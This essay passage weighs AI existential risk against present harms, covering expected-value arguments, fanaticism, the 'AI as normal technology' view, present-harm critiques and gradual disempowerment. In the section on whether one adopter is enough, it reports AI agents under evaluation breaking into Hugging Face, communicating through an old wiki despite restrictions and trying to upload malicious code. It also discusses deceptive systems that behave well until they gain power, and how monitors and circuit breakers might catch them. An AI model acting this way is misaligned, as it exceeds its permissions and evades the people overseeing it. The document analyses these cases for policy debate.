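Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use near misses, statistical models and trends to estimate unprecedented risks, and point out that a decision often requires only that the risk exceed some low value. For AI they start from Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk over a century, the product of a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. They call the AI estimates their most speculative, and note that researchers' answers to one earlier survey shifted implausibly with the wording. Even so, if every reasonable estimate in the worked case were above 0.6 per cent, the disagreement between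 them would not affect the choice.

Their approach works less well for estimating the effect of a programme. Shulman and Thornley assume that their measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. To make this plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

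### Adding future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a billion years.

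Bostrom calculates that if Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there could be 10^16 future lives (ten thousand trillion). Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. In the worked case, the programme would beat its rival even if the chance that an explosion kills everyone were only five in a billion. Almost any estimate of that chance would favour the programme, so it would seem not to matter that nobody can measure it.

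Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such calculations go wrong in three ways, even if we grant that additional happy lives make the world better.

The first mistake is to overlook how long the risk of extinction would have to stay low. To reach 10^16 lives, humanity has to survive ten million centuries in a row. For even a one in 100 million chance of that, the risk would have to fall to about two in a million per century. Many people who work on the subject put it at 15 to 20 per cent for this century. The reduction that Bostrom presents as minute is therefore enormous, and most of it depends on later generations.

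Calculations of this kind also leave out background risk, the other dangers people still face after surviving one. With a 20 per cent risk in every century, Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives falls to about 4 billion, fewer than the number of people alive today. Thorstad applied these two corrections to a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. In the most favourable version, the cost of saving a year of life rose from at most $5 to between $250 and $1,000, while the best global health charities save one for about $100.

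Finally, Earth's capacity to support people is a poor guide to how many people there will be. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. If they settle at the levels demographers expect, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

Thorstad's figures make a large difference to the worked case:

| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved if an explosion has a 10% chance of killing everyone | If the chance is 0.1% |
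| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion alive now | 1.6 million | 16,000 |
| Plus 4 billion (20% risk in every later century) | 2.4 million | 24,000 |
| Plus 30 billion (low birth rates, no later catastrophe) | 7.6 million | 76,000 |
| Plus 100 billion (1% risk in every later century) | 22 million | 220,000 |
| Plus 10^16 (Bostrom's figure) | 2 trillion | 20 billion |

In the first three rows, the comparison with 100,000 certain lives still depends on the probability. Counting future generations settles it only if humanity can expect a long and populous future. Oddly, this means the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower, as Harris also describes in *Summary*, an outline of another of Thorstad's papers. But that reasoning concerns the value of the future, and for people already alive, the same proportional cut in risk is more valuable when the risk is higher.

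The main reply to Thorstad is that risk may be high now but soon fall to a very low level and stay there, an idea known as the time of perils. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect this. Settlements in space would protect humanity from any disaster on a single planet, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee trouble. Someone who thinks the arrival of superintelligence is the greatest danger may find the idea natural, since people have to get through it only once. Thorstad thinks too much of the case depends on this striking claim. But a supporter needn't be confident of it, because even a 1 per cent chance of 10^16 future lives is 100 trillion expected lives, far more than in any other row of the table.

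### Fanaticism

That last step relies on a small chance of a vast benefit, and the same reasoning can justify almost anything. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that, for any good a person could do for certain, a tiny chance of some much greater good is better. Harris's summary of a paper on the subject compares two charities. One distributes mosquito nets and will probably save a life with a £1,500 donation. The other hopes to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, and admits that this is probably physically impossible. If the imagined benefit is large enough, the second charity has the higher expected value.

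Most people would give to the first, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why without accepting something worse. Wilkinson (2020) sets out the difficulties in *In defense of fanaticism*. If you could save a million people for certain, you might give that up for a 99 per cent chance of saving a billion, and then give that up for a 98 per cent chance of saving a trillion. Each trade looks sensible, but enough of them, in small enough steps, leave you with a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff. To avoid that, you have to refuse one of the trades, which means letting a very slight drop in probability outweigh an increase in the payoff of any size. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney prefers a middle position in which reason neither requires nor forbids taking the long shot.

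The worked case isn't fanatical if it counts only present people. The programme has a one in 5,000 chance of preventing extinction, and people buy insurance against less likely events. The fanaticism objection is much stronger when someone defends the priority claim with a probability of a few in a billion and an enormous number of future lives.

Even someone who accepts fanaticism can't use those future lives to rank an explosion above other extinction threats, because an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would prevent just as many of them. Ordinary good works may also affect the distant future. Bostrom writes that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change the total existential risk, for better or worse, by enough to outweigh the direct benefit. If so, the indirect effects of work on present harms also matter enormously, and nobody knows how to calculate those either.

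### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley think that governments should leave the argument from future generations out of their decisions. It would justify cutting pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not stand for that. They show that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis US agencies apply to road safety already supports much more spending on catastrophes:

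1. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount of 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.
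4. The measures would cost less than $400 billion.

This is a good argument for taking catastrophes seriously, but it gives little reason to put AI first. Of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley list, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for pandemics, where the case for spending is also better grounded. The pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they prevented only outbreaks as bad as COVID-19, and we have some idea from the historical record how often those occur.

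If present lives are what matter, the lives that AI might save count too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would extend this to 1,400. On those assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately would give people a higher average life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. When he allows for safety research that gradually lowers the risk, the best delay is a few years or less in most of the scenarios he considers.

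Counting the benefits lost through delay can reverse the result of the worked case. Suppose the programme reduces the risk by delaying superintelligence, and that an explosion which went well would immediately end all 170,000 daily deaths. With an 18 per cent chance of such an explosion, each day of delay adds about 31,000 expected deaths. After about seven weeks, the delay would cause more expected deaths than the programme prevents. The assumption that all deaths would end immediately is extremely generous, and a programme that made AI safer without delaying it would not add these deaths. But an argument for delay based on saving people alive today also has to count those who would die during the delay.

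In his 2013 paper, Bostrom counted future generations equally and called a delay of even several million years "brief". He reaches a different conclusion about delay in the 2026 paper, almost entirely because he deliberately leaves future generations out.

The result also depends on how people feel about risk. In Jones's (2025) slides on AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, people who are fairly tolerant of risk would accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. People with more typical caution would accept 2 per cent or less, because extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich. If AI also halved death rates, even cautious people would accept about 25 per cent. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent. The life-expectancy formula does lead to strange results, such as justifying killing 96 per cent of people for certain if the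 other 4 per cent then lived for 1,400 years.

### Claims of people harmed now

Comparing total harms leaves out who suffers each harm and who is responsible for it. If a faulty AI system leads the police to arrest an innocent person, that person has a claim against the police and perhaps the company that sold the system. A court would not dismiss the case on the grounds that the compensation could do more good preventing extinction. Thorstad lists possible objections to putting existential risk first, including duties to repair past wrongs, people's rights, and doubts about adding up harms to different people.

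Doubts about adding together different people's claims can reverse the result of the worked case, even at the original 10 per cent. The programme lowers each person's risk of death by one in 5,000. If the 100,000 people whom the rival would save are already known, each of them will die without it. Someone who compares claims one person at a time will help them, because no one else has nearly as much at stake. If nobody knows who they are, and they could be anyone in the world, the rival lowers each person's risk by only one in 80,000, and the programme has the stronger claim.

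The people whom an intelligence explosion might kill also have claims of justice, since most of them never agreed to the risk and would have no legal recourse afterwards. Justice therefore doesn't require putting every present harm ahead of every future one. Some obligations, however, shouldn't be ranked against other goals at all. A charity can compare expected lives saved when choosing where to send its next donation, but a company that has injured someone still owes that person a remedy, even if it funds safety research.

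The Brookings Institution's case for dealing with present harms first is weaker on this point. Its *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that researchers with limited resources should concentrate on urgent problems because dangerous AI was still remote, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" of agents close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. The measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 have made that claim outdated. Resources are still limited, but that doesn't determine which problem should come first.

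### Mistakes that nobody can undo

People learned to make aircraft safer by investigating crashes. Grey and Segerie point out that this approach fails for an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be able to apply the lesson afterward. Precautions have to come first, which can be a good reason to act early even when the stakes are not astronomical.

Suppose a new AI system has a 90 per cent chance of producing a benefit of 20 and a 10 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of 100, in any units. Launching it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8. Suppose also that a year of testing would reveal whether the system is dangerous but reduce the total value by 2. Waiting, and then launching only a safe system, is worth 0.9 × 20 − 2, or 16. Waiting doubles the value of the decision even though the loss is only five times the size of the benefit. If people could instead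 switch off a bad system after a loss of only 5, launching immediately would be worth 17.5, more than waiting.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its costs are irreversible. Bostrom's 2013 paper applies the idea to values, arguing that people may be badly mistaken about what a good future would contain and so should preserve their ability to find out and change course.

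Waiting is useful only if people learn something from it and act on what they learn. In the example, if the developers launch the system whatever the test shows, they get 6 instead of 8 and have wasted the year. Similarly, when Bostrom added safety tests to his model of superintelligence, the best plan was to launch early if the tests went well and wait if they went badly. Under many of his assumptions, the best time to pause was after the system existed but before its full deployment, when researchers could study it directly. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

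This argument favours measures that create or protect choices, such as independent tests and the practical ability to pause. It gives weaker support for stopping permanently, which also closes off a choice. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes humanity permanently failing to develop, even if everyone survives. Some present harms are also irreversible for the people who suffer them, since nobody can give back years spent in prison or a life lost while waiting for a cure.

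### The next unit of effort

The next dollar may be poorly spent on a huge risk if nobody knows how to reduce it. Suppose in the worked case the programme costs a billion dollars, and each further billion achieves a quarter as much as the one before. The first saves 1.6 million expected lives, the second 400,000, the third 100,000 and the fourth 25,000. If the rival also costs a billion, it does as much good as the third billion and more than the fourth, even though the chance of extinction is still almost 2 per cent.

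Jones builds the same distinction into a model of how much society should spend on AI risk. At the best level of spending, the ratio of safety spending to ordinary consumption equals the effectiveness of spending times the size of the risk times the value of a person's remaining life. For a rough lower bound, suppose that raising spending by 1 per cent lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its level, that the risk is 1 per cent, and that a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. The ratio is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

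His fuller model gives much larger figures. In the main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction within about a decade. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and a whole year's national income would eliminate half of this avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year, even with no weight on future generations. If spending is only a fifth as effective, the best amount is zero, although the risk is the same. But if a year's income would eliminate four fifths of the avoidable risk instead of half, the best amount also falls, to 12.5 per cent, because less money is needed. The best amount to spend is therefore a poor measure of how serious a problem is.

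Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for this and the other inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of national income, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. The average depends heavily on the ranges he chose, which allowed for spending to be anything from useless to very effective. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". If so, the next dollar may still be one of the most useful, as the first billion was in the example, provided there are promising projects to spend it on.

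## The view that AI changes society gradually and should be governed by ordinary means

People who hold the governance view think that mostly familiar measures, such as safety standards, inspections, liability law and secure computers, would make AI safer whether or not an intelligence explosion ever came. They expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave time for these measures to work. If they are right about the measures, preventing an explosion is a less attractive use of money.

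The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They leave out military AI, which they think needs its own analysis. This is a large omission, because Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a small lead in AI into a decisive advantage over its rivals.

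### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes that people lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products for particular jobs. Adoption is the decision of a person or company to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through society. Each process has its own speed, and AI has large effects on the economy only after diffusion.

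Suppose a new method takes two years to invent, five years to turn into good products and another twenty to spread. If AI made invention instantaneous, the whole process would shrink only from 27 years to 25. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. The faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic concerns invention, so it is not enough to refute them.

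Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners who only replaced steam with electricity gained little. Productivity rose when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently and giving them more autonomy.

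Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same delay with AI. A study by Alexander Bick and two other economists found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done while using it. These figures are more than two years old, so the level is out of date, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters.

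### Where mistakes are expensive

Adoption should be slowest where errors do the most damage. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped list about fifty uses of machine learning that predict how individuals will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical formulas, and none used a transformer.

Complex models are hard to test. One example is a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with the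 tool, and that a newer version performs better.

Driverless cars are another example of AI advancing gradually. They improve through a loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. The program AlphaZero also improved through a loop, by playing chess against itself, and became better than any human in a few hours. But each round of the loop for cars puts people at risk, so companies could expand only a little at a time, and the process took more than two decades.

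The sepsis tool is an awkward example for this argument, though. The title of the medical study that exposed its errors calls it "widely implemented", so hospitals had adopted it before anyone outside Epic had shown that it worked. Even if adoption is slow on average, particular organisations can still rush into bad products, and the slow average doesn't protect their patients.

### One adopter may be enough

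The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion needs only AI companies to adopt AI, and the usual obstacles to adoption are weakest there. A company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it finishes training. No regulator has to approve this, the staff already know how to use such models, and a failed experiment wastes computing power instead of injuring a patient. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy, such as in hospitals, courts and factories, would not stop the loop unless it left the company without enough revenue to buy the chips it needed.

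Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, so the speed at which companies develop it isn't directly relevant. The events of 2026 have made this harder to defend. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and no customer had adopted them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes further cases in which OpenAI agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. One could count a company's internal use of a model as deployment, and the principle would still hold. But then deployment can happen within days, and caution elsewhere doesn't protect people from it.

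Another reply is that past technologies did not do research. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo, but an AI system might plan the new layout, write the software and train the staff itself. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this disagreement central in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members expect AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and to emerge so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do become irrelevant. *AI is not normal technology* makes the more modest point that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies.

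Some of the limits would remain even with much better AI. Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, where a machine cannot read it. Testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people, and societies will not let companies run as many of these experiments as they like. The case for these limits is convincing for medicine and government, but less so for a new company staffed mostly by AI, which has no old habits to change and could take business from established rivals.

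Narayanan adds two reasons to doubt that more automation brings proportionally more progress. First, many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have benefited. Second, individual scientists have become more productive, while the progress of science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen this slowdown, because researchers who all consult the same few models may converge on the same ideas.

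Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report a more direct test, in which leading AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote it up. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is good evidence that the agents of 2026 could not do the whole job alone. But Narayanan concedes that such limits may disappear in the near future, and he does not rest his case on them. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, nearly every group of forecasters expected less progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. This weakens the case for limits on invention, but not the case for slow adoption.

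### Control by many ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor don't find "superintelligence" a useful concept. They focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, and point out that people have always gained power through tools. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because chance limits how accurate forecasts can be. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, because people's resistance limits how well persuasion can work.

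Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that capable systems will become powerful, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from acquiring power.

This does not require a person to approve every action. They think that arrangement usually fails, because the person either approves everything without looking or makes the system so slow that a less careful competitor wins. They prefer methods between that extreme and full trust in the machine:

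- Auditors check a system before a company deploys it, and again at intervals.
- Monitoring software alerts a person when behaviour departs from what the operators expect.
- Circuit breakers halt everything past a set threshold. Stock exchanges added new ones after a crash in 2010 in which automated trading probably played a part.
- Each system gets only the access it needs for its task, a rule that security engineers call least privilege.
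- Designers make actions reversible wherever they can.

Organisations also tend to give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that takes orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of a system that behaves well while the stakes are low because it expects more power later. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and note that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to look for signs of it. People who worry about losing control of AI disagree with them about whether those methods work well enough.

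In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to provide much of the pressure to make AI safe, and regulation to strengthen that pressure. Among driverless car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while Uber had to sell its unit after a poor safety record and Cruise lost its licence and then closed. They give social media as a counterexample, because companies competed to make their feeds more compelling and regulators were slow to act. A car crash has an obvious cause and hurts the manufacturer's reputation at once, but it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed a teenager or an election. Even for cars, people needed decades to accept that safety was the manufacturer's responsibility. Ordinary institutions learn, but often only after many people have died, and they would have to learn much faster if AI spread quickly.

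### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies use licences, export controls or bans on releasing models openly to limit who can build or obtain dangerous AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience. They argue that a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a marketing department and a fraudster could ask for the same persuasive email. It is better to defend against fraud where the email arrives, with email filters, secure browsers and trained staff, which also work against scams written by people.

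The disagreement would matter less if governments could simply do both, but some policies help in one future and hurt in the other:

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If uncontrollable superintelligence is near |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports, early warning, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Stronger defences for computer networks and against engineered diseases | Helps | Helps |
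| Open models, competition, several regulators instead of one | Helps, by spreading power and defences | Makes AI harder to contain |
| Licences and limits on who may build advanced AI | Hurts, by concentrating power in a few companies | May help contain it |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the first two rows without reservation and would pursue the third cautiously, ready to change course. The arguments over selling American chips to China depend on the same choice. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) explains that if the most capable model decides everything, selling chips to a rival looks reckless. If AI resembles electricity, whose technology the world builds on is what matters, and refusing to sell pushes China to develop its own chips.

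Nonproliferation also has a practical problem. Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She criticises opponents of nonproliferation who stop there, because showing that a policy would fail does not reduce the danger. She proposes using the interval, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences before the ability spreads. That plan relies on some delay at the frontier, so it combines elements of both approaches.

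The strongest objection to relying on resilience is that governments have not built much of it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor answer a writer who agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far but wanted "extraordinary" measures against cyber and biological threats, including limits on what companies may release. They discuss ways to improve resilience without such measures, and why governments have been reluctant to fund that work. They conclude that getting policy right is hard but would also help with later technologies. That may be true, but resilience measures can't stop attacks until they are funded. If governments keep neglecting them, temporarily restricting the most dangerous models could be the better of two poor options.

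### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, which disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found this strange, since a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same standard, a single impressive product should not refute them. Still, the past year has tested some of their predictions. They had expected AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, at few real-world intellectual tasks. Research mathematics, where AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, now seems to be one.

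When Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, they still held their main claim from 2025, that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than model capabilities do. They also still wanted alignment to be only one defence among many.

They have changed how they treat self-improvement and institutions. The 2025 essay mentioned recursive self-improvement briefly, as perhaps possible but more likely to come as a gradual increase in automation. Measuring progress towards it is now first on STABL's research agenda. In the essay, they also approved of regulators who focus on how people use AI and mostly leave its development alone. By September 2026, Narayanan was describing a fully closed research loop as a promising target for regulation. Such a rule would apply to development inside the laboratory, before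 there was any product to use.

Kapoor and colleagues have also become more critical of existing institutions. The essay relied on these institutions as a source of continuity, while the STABL announcement calls for "dramatic institutional change". Sceptics often respond to predictions that AI will soon cure most diseases by pointing out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but want to know whether trials could safely be faster. They criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, for example by resisting driverless cars that are safer than human drivers.

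This creates some tension with the original argument, because slow adoption gives people time to notice and correct mistakes, and removing bottlenecks would leave them less. The two aims are compatible if reformers can speed up useful applications without speeding up dangerous ones, but that requires careful, well-staffed institutions, which are in short supply.

### Critics who start from present harms

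Other critics want to govern AI by ordinary means for a different reason. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues warned that language models absorb the prejudices of the text they learn from, use a lot of energy, and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. When thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in developing the largest models, the four replied that the harms of AI come from the choices of people and companies, and that regulators should hold those companies responsible.

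Their complaint covers several kinds of harm, of which discrimination is the best documented. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but were never above 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A later audit by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies had greatly reduced the errors for darker-skinned women. Here governance worked as the governance view intends, with researchers measuring a harm, publishing the results and checking whether the remedy helped.

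Better accuracy does not solve every problem, however. A face recognition system that works equally well on everyone is also a better tool for a government that wants to track protesters, so the objection to surveillance gets stronger as the technology improves. Better accuracy also does not help the workers who label data for AI systems. In January 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could teach its systems to filter them out.

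The remaining complaint is that power is concentrated in a few companies, which own most of the chips, data and models and influence what the public hears about AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic appeared just before the company sold shares to the public. He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, since the phrase suggests a machine acting alone when executives are deciding to automate research and investors are paying for it. The timing of METR's estimate is a good reason to want someone with nothing to gain to check the evidence that Anthropic redacted, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

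These critics favor some of the same policies as Narayanan and Kapoor but are less optimistic about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to spread, with safeguards, because they think it is useful. Many of the critics want people to be free to refuse it. Some also dislike the word "normal". The education writer Audrey Watters, for example, titled a November talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Others worry that companies will cite the phrase "normal technology" to argue against regulation of any kind. A review on the legal site Jotwell rejects that reading because the essay's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs or environmental damage.

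This critique's low estimate of what language models can do is its most dated part. A system that solves open mathematical problems is doing more than repeating plausible phrases, whether or not it understands them. But a biased hiring program harms applicants regardless of its intelligence, and more employers may rely on a more capable one. Another argument, which Gebru and Émile Torres made in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), has aged better. They wrote that engineers test a product against a defined purpose, so nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. General-purpose agents make this problem worse.

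Some of these critics also say that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harms they describe. That is a separate claim, and evidence of present harm does not establish it.

### Jobs and the question of cause

It is harder to show that AI caused job losses than to show that a face recognition program made errors. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, had lost many jobs, but that AI mostly gave professionals modest help instead of replacing them.

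Total white-collar employment is a poor measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated, because employers could also have cut back in response to higher interest rates or after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that people used generative AI for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours in August 2024. At that level, it was probably not yet doing enough work to explain a large fall in employment. But employers may also hold off hiring because they *expect* AI to do the work soon.

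Comparing workers inside the same company gives better evidence. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this with payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that affected a whole company. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. One would expect this pattern if AI can do the routine tasks that companies give to beginners. Other causes that affected the same occupations could also explain it, such as a slump in the hiring of young programmers after the pandemic boom.

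If AI turns out to be the cause, people will still disagree about what to do. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares what OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio said on a podcast. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people, whether displaced workers will find new work without government help, and whether a change that is good on average justifies the disruption.

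The evidence against the sepsis tool is clearer than the jobs figures because researchers could compare its warnings with what happened to patients. The comparison showed that the tool made mistakes, but not how many patients were harmed as a result. A job that an employer never advertised is even harder to investigate. It involves no accident and no obvious victim, so a system built around incident reports may never record it.

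### When small harms add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that harms of this kind could become an existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, with an "accumulative" one, in which AI gradually weakens several parts of society at once. Manipulation reduces trust in news and elections, insecure software exposes power grids and banks to attack, and job losses and surveillance turn citizens against their governments. These problems make one another worse, because division makes it harder to pass security laws and each successful attack deepens the division. Eventually a shock that the society could once have survived causes a collapse from which it never recovers.

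A simple example shows why this can happen without warning. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100, a shock of size 40 arrives about every ten years, and AI-related harms lower the limit by 3 points a year. The first shock does limited damage, and because the limit falls slowly, no single year's loss is large enough to make people act. After twenty years the limit has fallen to 40, and the next ordinary shock destroys the society.

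In the same example, if institutions repair 3 points of damage a year, the limit never falls. If they repair 2, the society has sixty years instead of twenty. The danger is therefore existential only if damage outpaces repair for a long time in many countries and people fail to change course as conditions worsen.

The last step, from gradual social damage to existential catastrophe, is the hardest to accept. Societies have collapsed many times, but others have survived or replaced them, and humanity recovered from both the Black Death and two world wars. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kasirzadeh that gradual social damage deserves more attention than a sudden takeover. But they think this damage is unlikely to be existential, and they worry less about attackers than about what companies do in the ordinary pursuit of profit. If they are right, gradual harm could still be severe, because a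 long decline in democracy would be a disaster even if humanity eventually recovered.

### How people could lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, gives a more direct route to permanent loss. It requires no attack, no collapse and no AI system that disobeys its owner. The argument has four steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
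2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another. Organisations that make the switch outcompete those that don't.
3. People lose leverage as organisations stop depending on them.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in others. Companies that need few workers can spend their profits on influencing politics, for example, and a government that lives off taxes on those companies has less reason to listen to voters.

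Suppose a general strike today would stop 60 per cent of a country's production. If AI later does 95 per cent of the work that the strikers do now, the same strike would stop only 3 per cent, and the government could ignore it. The result is the same whether the change takes five years or fifty. Making each AI system obey its owner does not prevent this, because the owners are replacing people.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil. Such governments can pay for police and public services without taxing their citizens much, and many of them are undemocratic. The best reply is that Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, with a public fund that invests the money for its citizens. People can get leverage from law and ownership as well as from labour. If they own shares in the AI economy and courts enforce their rights, they could lose their jobs and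 still keep their power. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and people would similarly need to secure those rights while governments still depended on their labour.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject step 2. They expect people to move into specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. They acknowledge that companies will always be tempted to hand AI larger tasks from start to finish, but think the resulting errors will discourage them, since poorly controlled AI is too unreliable to make business sense. This is a good argument while AI is unreliable. As AI improves, removing human oversight costs companies less, so they have less reason to keep people in charge just as those people lose leverage. Only law would then keep people in charge, and each year of delay would leave them with less power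 to get such a law passed.

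## Whether attention to one kind of risk takes it from the other

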